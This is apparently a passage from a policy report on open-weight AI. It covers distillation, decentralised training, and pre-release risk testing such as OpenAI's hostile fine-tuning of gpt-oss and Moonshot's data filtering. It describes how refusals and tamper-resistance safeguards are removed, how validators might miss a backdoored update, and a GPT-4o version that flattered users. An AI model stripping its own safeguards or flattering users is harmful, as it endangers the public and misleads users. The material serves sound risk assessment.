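China's Commerce Ministry argues that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies, but a laboratory can do most of its training before the American model appears and add data distilled from it in the last few weeks.

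The evidence suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers catch up faster, especially at programming and long tasks that use software tools, but that they could build good models without it. Interconnects also doubts that distillation determines whether open models keep up.

If distillation from closed models stopped completely, open-weight models would probably fall a few more months behind while their developers worked out for themselves what they now copy. The gap would keep growing after that only if those developers also improved their models more slowly than closed developers did.

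Distillation from closed models is unlikely to stop completely. Laboratories still have the data they collected earlier, and they can buy records of other people's conversations with closed models or turn to whichever closed model has the weakest defences. Smaller developers can also train on the outputs of open models. Ai2, for example, trained Olmo 3 partly on reasoning from Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B. These developers would suffer more if the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights than if Anthropic blocked every distiller.

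The effects of the countermeasures will be better evidence than either side has offered so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's announcement, so Moonshot had probably already collected its training data. Models that begin post-training in 2027 will be the first to be fully affected. If they fall further behind on private programming and agent tasks but keep up in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and a stronger model's outputs matter less, distillation was probably important. A chip shortage would more likely slow progress on both.

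## Training one model on scattered computers

The developers described so far train on large clusters of chips that a company or a government owns. Decentralised training would let people without a cluster combine their machines over the internet. By March 2026, a changing group of strangers had trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way. But it performed only about as well as models from 2023, and training it took roughly a thousandth of the computation that goes into the largest closed models.

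### Why machines usually train side by side

In the simplest kind of large training run, every machine holds a full copy of the model. At each step, each machine works through its own share of the text and calculates how every weight should change. The machines then average these changes before starting the next step, so all the copies stay identical.

Each training step on a model with 10 billion parameters produces 10 billion changes to send. At 2 bytes each, the update is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. A step in a data centre often takes less than a second, so chips connected by that link would spend over 99% of their time waiting. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that servers inside a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second. That cuts the wait to about a second, and engineers can avoid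 most of it by sending data while the chips work.

Home connections are much slower. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

The other difficulty is reliability, because one failed machine stalls all the others. Meta controlled all the hardware in its training run for Llama 3.1 405B and still had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and volunteers' machines drop out far more often.

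### Exchanging updates less often

If the machines exchange updates every 500 steps instead of after each one, the 160 seconds work out at about a third of a second per step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed a way to do this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and the method goes as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights, θ.
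2. Each participant trains its copy alone, on its own data, for a fixed number of steps. Participant r ends up with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
3. Each participant calculates the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, and sends it to the others.
4. Everyone applies the average difference to the shared starting weights: new θ = θ − α × (average of all Δᵣ). The number α controls how far the model moves. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so the model keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
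5. Everyone starts the next round from the new θ.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and two participants' training moves it to 0.53 and 0.51. Subtracting each trained value from 0.50 gives −0.03 and −0.01, which average −0.02. With α equal to 1 and no momentum, the new weight is 0.52, the average of the two trained values.

The method loses some quality because the copies diverge while they train separately, and averaging them is not the same as training one model on all the data. Douillard and colleagues found no loss with eight participants compared with ordinary training, but later results were less favourable. From results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same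 effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

### Compressing updates and splitting the model

Participants can also send less data each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained the 72-billion-parameter model with SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The whole update shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each participant keeps most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's update, so small but consistent changes eventually become large enough to send.

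Compression does not reduce the hardware each participant needs, because everyone still has to hold and train the full model. The Covenant run was open to anyone, but very few people could afford to join. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

The alternative is to split the model, so that one machine holds the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each machine then needs only a single graphics card to take part. The machines must pass intermediate results along the chain for every batch of text and pass corrections back, so they communicate constantly. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research compressed this traffic about a hundredfold. They also gave each part of the model to several machines, and kept the copies synchronized by averaging a random 5% of their weights every 20 training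 steps.

Splitting a model across computers works better when the model is larger. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that machines exchange but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems. Generating those attempts takes much of the chip time, and separate machines can do it without communicating with one another. Each machine sends back only text, which takes up kilobytes instead of gigabytes. The machines have to download new weights from time to time, but they can keep working with a version that is a few updates old.

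The American company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped post-train Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The machines that generated attempted answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model's weights. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster. Epoch AI thinks the success of INTELLECT-3 prepares the way for larger decentralised runs, but INTELLECT-3 also suggests that a company with access to a cluster will probably use it.

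### The largest runs

The table covers the main pre-training runs up to late 2026. Most of the computation figures use a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Participants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, invited | Chips busy 82% of the time |
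| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Invited | – |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI's Templar network, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in all | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 at a time, 330 in all | 63% of an H100 cluster's |
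| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented chips | About 65% of data-centre speed |

Covenant-72B is the largest completed run. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and K2 (65.5%), a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. Both were trained on ordinary clusters with more data. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than either on a test of common-sense sentence completion. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. Decentralised training has improved a great deal, but Covenant-72B is only roughly level with Llama 2, which came out in July 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

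The 94.5% figure excludes submitted work that went unused. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work each round, and the network used work from 16.9 of them. Counting everyone's chips, about 65% of the computing time went into the model.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but received less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days because of the cost, having shown that a model of that size could be split between 16 machines in different places. The 65% figure excludes pauses for synchronisation, and with those included the run was a little over half as fast as a data centre. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration on four machines with a larger model, of 176 billion parameters. These demonstrations are useful engineering tests, but they don't produce models worth running.

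Pluralis-8B came closest to the popular idea of volunteers sharing their home computers, as most of the machines had consumer graphics cards. But many participants were probably using servers, because the median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, while a good home computer has perhaps 64.

### Checking and paying strangers

A faulty machine may send an update so large that it swamps everyone else's. A dishonest participant may copy another's work to collect a reward, and a hostile one may try to damage the model. In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter training run to anyone, and it collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. For Orion-100B, the company used only machines it had rented.

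Covenant's network relied on a system called Gauntlet to check participants' updates. In each round, a program called a validator tests some of the updates by measuring how well the model predicts small samples of text before and after each one is applied. It ranks participants by their record over time. The validator also compares each tested update's effect on the text assigned to that participant with its effect on random text. Training on the assigned text should improve the model more on that text, so a participant whose update does better on random text gets a negative score. The network also scales updates to a typical size so that none can dominate the average.

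These checks catch updates that make the model worse at predicting text. They would probably miss one that slightly improved prediction while also training the model to misbehave in response to a rare phrase.

Pluralis does more of its checking before a machine joins. A central server tests each machine's memory and connection, confirms that it is running unmodified software, and issues a digital credential that other machines can verify. Pluralis also kept the first and last parts of the model on its own computers. In smaller experiments, training worsened when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered after the researchers removed the failing machines.

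Reinforcement learning on problems with definite answers is easier to check. *Bittensor Subnet 47* describes a system in which participants commit to their results before validators repeat a random sample of the work. If someone fakes 10% of their results and a validator checks 30 of them at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

Templar ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, so their pay depends on what investors think the currency is worth and on who controls the network. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, alleging that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still held authority over a supposedly decentralised system. The currency fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, according to two articles in The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) and the later *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending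 subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The later article adds that Steeves called the token sales at issue small but did not answer the claim of effective control over network upgrades.

Steeves then replaced Templar with a contest called Teutonic. Participants try to improve the current best model, and whoever made the best one collects all the rewards, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. Checking is simple because validators only have to compare two finished models on the same text. But the contest wastes a lot of work, since only 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded in 70 days.

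The winning model, with 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is about eight times as large, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. But the developers did not name the 12 datasets used in the contest or report whether they had looked for benchmark questions in the training data. The contest also avoids the original problem of training one model across the internet. Many owners take part, but each trains a complete model on whatever hardware they have.

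### The distance to frontier training

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the number used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range.

The computing power used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this to happen. It concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger decentralised runs, but that their developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade, because they are limited by how much hardware people will contribute. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project,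 could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷.

Growth already seems to have slowed. To stay on the trend, someone would have to finish a run of about 10²⁵ operations by March 2027. Teutonic's founder promised a trillion-parameter model, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes the planned successor as having 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active for each token. Reaching 10²⁵ operations with that design would take more than 200 trillion tokens, about six times what Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

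### Whether it could replace company or state funding

Decentralised training changes who supplies the chips, but someone still has to pay for them. The round times and batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report imply that the Covenant run took roughly 1,900 hours. Renting the hardware at $50 an hour for each of the 24 active participants would have cost a little over $2 million. Training the Swiss model Apertus took about 13 times as much computation, on a public supercomputer.

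Supporters argue that scattered hardware is cheaper. Cruz points out that 16 older A100 chips, enough for one copy of Orion-100B, rent for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for eight B200s. But the B200s can do more than three times as many calculations, so the A100s cost more for the same amount of work. Any saving would have to come from hardware that would otherwise sit idle, or from machines whose owners can take them back at short notice. Macrocosmos plans to try both. The economic argument will be much stronger if it can complete a full training run on them for less than a rented cluster would cost.

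Volunteers may be willing to offer more computing power than networks can use. Pluralis received requests from 612 internet addresses and turned away all but 208, mostly because it had limited the run to 60 outside machines at a time. But donations of ordinary computing power can support much larger runs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project that depends on one donor, the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife Lori, for the computing power to train on 18 trillion tokens. With 23 billion parameters active for each token, the run needs about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

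Pluralis has a different plan for paying contributors. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to split a model between machines so that contributors can train and run it together without anyone obtaining the complete weights. They could then sell access and share the income. This might well attract more money than cryptocurrency rewards, but the result would be a closed model with many owners, and users would lose access if the network shut down.

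Decentralised training therefore can't replace companies and governments as the main source of strong open models, at least for the rest of this decade. It could supply small and medium-sized models that no company wants to pay for. It could be even more useful for reinforcement learning on existing open models, but that depends on someone continuing to publish good ones.

### Rules that rely on large data centres

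Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find the places where companies train powerful models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that this approach is attractive because large clusters are easy to detect and belong to a few organisations. According to the paper, the approach could be weakened if big companies spread a training run over several distant sites, or if communities train models over the internet with no central point of control.

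Epoch AI warns that regulators could be "left scrambling" if training over the internet became practical for frontier models. Even if it never does, regulators cannot use data centres to enforce rules on models small enough for a scattered network to train. Those models will become more capable as networks grow and training methods improve.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes a calmer view. Leading companies can afford efficient data centres and have little reason to train over slow public connections. Their main reason to spread training across sites is that several gigawatts of electricity are hard to obtain in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Inspectors could still find the dozen sites,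 because each would use as much electricity as a city.

For now the calmer view is more convincing. The Covenant run used at most 20 accepted participants at a time, each with about eight B200s. Even if those 160 chips counted as one data centre, they would be less than half the threshold in the November US rule on renting computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Anyone who wanted to train such a model quietly could rent the same chips in a single building and finish sooner. Regulators would have more reason to worry if a network kept several thousand such chips working together for months, because it could then train models that today require a cluster large enough for regulators to notice.

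## Testing and safeguarding a model before publication

The developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to publish it before seeing how outsiders will change it. To judge whether it is safe, the developer has to test the version people will download and also estimate how dangerous others could make it.

### Why testing the released version is not enough

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. A high refusal rate shows that the refusal training worked, but not how much help the model could give if it complied.

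Users can also get around a closed model's refusals by rewording a request or splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Developers of closed models therefore often test a "helpful-only" version as well, trained to answer everything. They rely on filters and monitoring to keep customers from getting that level of help, and they can improve both after release.

An open developer cannot rely on either once the weights are public. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to add skills the released version lacked, and can keep trying for years, using methods that did not exist when the developer tested it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers need to test open models under tampering, which covers fine-tuning and any other change to the weights.

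The worst case depends on who tampers with the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers describe their imagined attacker in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect mainly well-funded groups to misuse the largest open models, because these models need expensive hardware. But one such group could publish its altered version, and others would then need only enough hardware to run it.

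### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the first large test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

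They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. From this model, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web search, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

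The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The results below combine the paper with OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used a slightly later version of the model.

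| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | 20% | Above the experts (the released version scored 0% because it refused) |
| Laboratory knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for a consensus of experts | Between the two, and within about a point of o3 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
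| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without help, like every other model tested |

A model passed a hacking challenge if it succeeded in any of 12 attempts, and allowing that many raises the score considerably. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass 72% of the time with 12 attempts, but only 27% with three. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to pass 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but on a live network the defenders would probably notice.

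Fine-tuning improved the biology results much more than the hacking results. Most of the gain in biology came from removing the model's refusals and adding web search. The original model did not refuse the hacking tasks, and it mostly failed them because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after fine-tuning, and the company published the weights. The margin in biology was smaller than the comparison with o3 suggests. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed model it treated as High in biology. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case because they had limited training data and gave the model only simple tools.

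METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, limited to what was possible within 14 working days, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would rate a model High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not show them to METR. Outsiders can therefore check the model's scores but not the conclusion OpenAI drew from them. This gap matters more for an open model, because a developer that sets its threshold too high cannot restrict access after releasing the weights.

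### Measuring marginal risk

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, which is the difference between two risks:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the model − risk if it does not

Nobody can measure either quantity directly, so testers use test scores. They take the new model's score, ideally after hostile fine-tuning, and subtract the best score people could already get with an existing open model, a closed model or ordinary web searches.

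The published scores from CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking show how much depends on the choices. CVE-Bench measures attacks on real flaws in web applications, and Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges. Gains are measured against the best earlier model in the table.

| Open model | Released | CVE-Bench | Gain | Cybench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 | – | 16.7 | – |
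| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0 | 9.3 | 35.5 | 18.8 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2 | 6.2 | 49.5 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 36.7 | None | 40.0 | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5 | 8.3 | 40.0 | None |

Kimi K2 Thinking raised the highest score among open models by 8.3 points on one of the two tests, but not on the other. It did not outscore the closed model GPT-5, which scored 65.6 and 73.5, on either test.

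A closed model is a fair baseline only if attackers can get the same help from it. Government testers often measure closed models with their safeguards switched off, but customers' requests pass through filters and can get them banned. Subtracting the closed model's full score from the open model's therefore makes the marginal risk of an open release look smaller than it is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge making the opposite error when they compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with open models they had not fine-tuned, which makes gpt-oss look riskier.

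The risk a model adds also depends on when it is published. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528. While OpenAI was still testing, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI judged that they had largely closed the gap. Publishing the same model a month or two earlier would have added more risk.

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do applies only to biology, and even there gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models at finding mistakes in unpublished procedures. For hacking, OpenAI compared it only with o3. In CAISI's figures, gpt-oss scored 14 points above R1-0528 on Cybench, but CAISI left out Qwen3 Thinking and the original Kimi K2, which might have narrowed the gap.

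In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on the dangers of open models and criticized many studies for having no baseline. Some early studies, for example, showed that people could get information about dangerous pathogens from a language model, but did not check how much a similar group could find with a search engine. Such a study may reveal a real danger, but it can't show that publishing the model would increase that danger. Zhang adds that even careful testers struggle to agree on a baseline.

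However, marginal risk should not be the only test, because small increases can add up. The best open score on CVE-Bench nearly doubled in ten months, from 26.7 to 50.5, although no single release added more than 9.3 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. This means setting a level of danger above which they will not publish a model, whatever competitors have already released.

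### Newer tests

Government institutes now test some open models before their weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published results for Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was therefore noticeably more dangerous than earlier open models but did not match the best closed ones.

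The institutes do not report fine-tuning Kimi K3, so their results are a lower bound on what the model can do. For hacking, that bound may be fairly close to the worst case, since fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. But gpt-oss was a much weaker model, and developers have since worked hardest on fixing the general failings that held it back.

Developers' own tests have improved less. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable evaluations. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Zhipu has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends that open developers act at lower levels of dangerous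 ability than closed ones, because open developers have fewer safeguards to fall back on. The recommendation would be more convincing if Zhipu published a worst-case test with its next GLM model.

Even very good tests may leave a developer unsure whether a model is safe. In February 2026, according to Zhang, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a model to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A closed developer with such doubts can release the model with restrictions and monitor its use, but an open developer must either publish it anyway or hold back a model that may be harmless.

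The clearest sign of inadequate testing would be an outside team fine-tuning a published model and getting results well above the developer's worst-case estimate. Nobody can make this comparison for most open models, because their developers never published an estimate.

### Refusal training

Developers can also make a model safer before they publish it, but some safeguards last much longer than others once people have the weights. Refusal training is among the weakest. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone standard safety training within dozens of steps of further training. Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Most people who want one therefore don't need to do any training themselves.

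Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models more willing to answer dangerous requests. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it, so it should test the model again afterwards.

Refusal training is still worth doing, because most people use a model without modifying it. It can stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice to someone who asks on impulse. But it shouldn't count for much in an assessment of whether determined attackers could misuse the weights.

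### Training for tamper resistance

Some researchers try to make the safeguards themselves harder to remove. One approach, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), builds simulated attacks into the training:

1. The developer makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it as an attacker would.
2. It measures how much dangerous ability the copy has gained.
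3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would gain less, while also training it to keep its ordinary skills.
4. It repeats the process with other attacks.

The researchers reported that their safeguards could withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat both. A defence trained against a narrow range of attacks may not work against others.

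Inventors of tamper-resistance methods often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack them, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Withstanding a few hundred steps of fine-tuning is several times better than refusal training achieves, but still a small obstacle. Tamper resistance would become useful for release decisions if breaking it cost independent teams, free to choose their own attacks, nearly as much as training a new model, but no published method comes close to that.

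### Removing hazardous material from training data

Filtering the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard, because an attacker can't recover knowledge the model never learned and has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

The strongest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without the text they had identified as related to biological threats. To find this text, the team searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then checked them with a small AI model. The models trained on filtered data had little knowledge of the removed subjects, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. These models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than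 ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, which a large developer could easily afford, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Mistakes are expensive because the developer may not discover that a filter failed until training is complete, and would then have to start again.

Training for ten thousand steps, or 300 million tokens, is also inexpensive, so resisting it offers limited protection. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model of this size on that many tokens would take about nine hours on a single H100, which would cost roughly $20 to rent. The main obstacle is finding that much suitable text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would slow an attacker.

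Another weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it wasn't trained on. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant document, the model could answer questions about it. Someone who gave the model a search tool could therefore get around part of the protection. Experts usually search better than novices, so a model that lacks background knowledge may still be less capable, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

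Data filtering had disappointing results for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the model's pre-training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Once neither model refused requests, they did about equally well on the biology tests. This is probably because a model can learn a subject from half the usual amount of text, so filtering makes a real difference only when it removes nearly all of it. Developers rarely disclose how much they removed, so their filters are hard to compare.

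Filtering seems to work best on whole areas of technical knowledge. It does little to prevent general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can easily pick up again. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders use the same skills, many of which are also part of ordinary programming.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to filter out hacking ability. It had noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, even though nobody had set out to teach it to attack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

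Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own on the target. These are Moonshot's results, from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
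| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the filtered version still scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3. The filter prevented only about a sixth of the increase that came with better general training.

The test was probably very small, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. All four scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had 21 tasks. If so, the unfiltered model solved 19 and the released model solved 17. That two-task difference could easily be luck, but the jump from the seven tasks Kimi K3 solved almost certainly isn't.

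The effect was small partly because Moonshot started late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. The other reason, which is harder to fix, is that K3.1 Pro is good at programming. It scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents, and a model that can understand a large program, test ideas and correct its own mistakes already has most of what it needs to attack one.

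People with the weights could also retrain the model on security tasks, so the unfiltered score of 90.5% is a better guide to the worst case than the released version's 81%. Such a comparison is more useful than a refusal rate, but few other developers have published one.

Moonshot justified the release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond that of models already available. It argued that open models should not advance AI's hacking abilities, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the model was also slightly behind DeepSeek's, which anyone could already download. Maier objects that outsiders could not check a comparison based on an internal test.

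A government test has since provided a partial check. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. On one of them, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

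Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, about five months before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind looks fair. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and monitors its use. An attacker who could never have used Mythos 5 gained far more from the release of K3.1 Pro than a comparison of the two models' scores suggests.

This kind of filtering can therefore delay dangerous hacking ability in open models, but probably not for long while general ability is rising this fast. If the gap between Moonshot's filtered and unfiltered versions shrinks in its next model, filtering late in training will have become mostly ineffective. If the gap grows much wider and a larger test confirms it, that would suggest that filtering earlier in training works.

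### Controls that only closed developers have

A closed developer can use all the safeguards available to an open-weight developer and several more. It can filter every request and answer, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, check customers' identities and ban accounts. It can also update the model for everyone, or withdraw it.

These controls are valuable mainly because tests miss some problems. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have replaced downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues made the comparison.

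Monitoring also shows a developer how people actually misuse a model, which helps it design better tests for the next one. Open developers get little of this information. They often do not know who is running their model or what it is being used for.

The controls on closed models also have limits. The distillation campaigns against Claude involved millions of exchanges, so a determined group can use a model heavily before a ban takes effect, and can then open new accounts. Monitoring requires the developer to process what customers write, which a hospital running its own model wants to avoid. If someone stole the weights, none of these controls would apply to the stolen copy.

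Hosts can give open models some of the same protection, since a company that serves Kimi K3.1 Pro can filter requests and ban customers as a closed developer can. This could matter for the largest models, which most people can't run themselves. But a banned customer can move to a less careful host, and a group that can afford to rent eight B300s doesn't need a host.

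## Comparing misuse, defence and accidents after release

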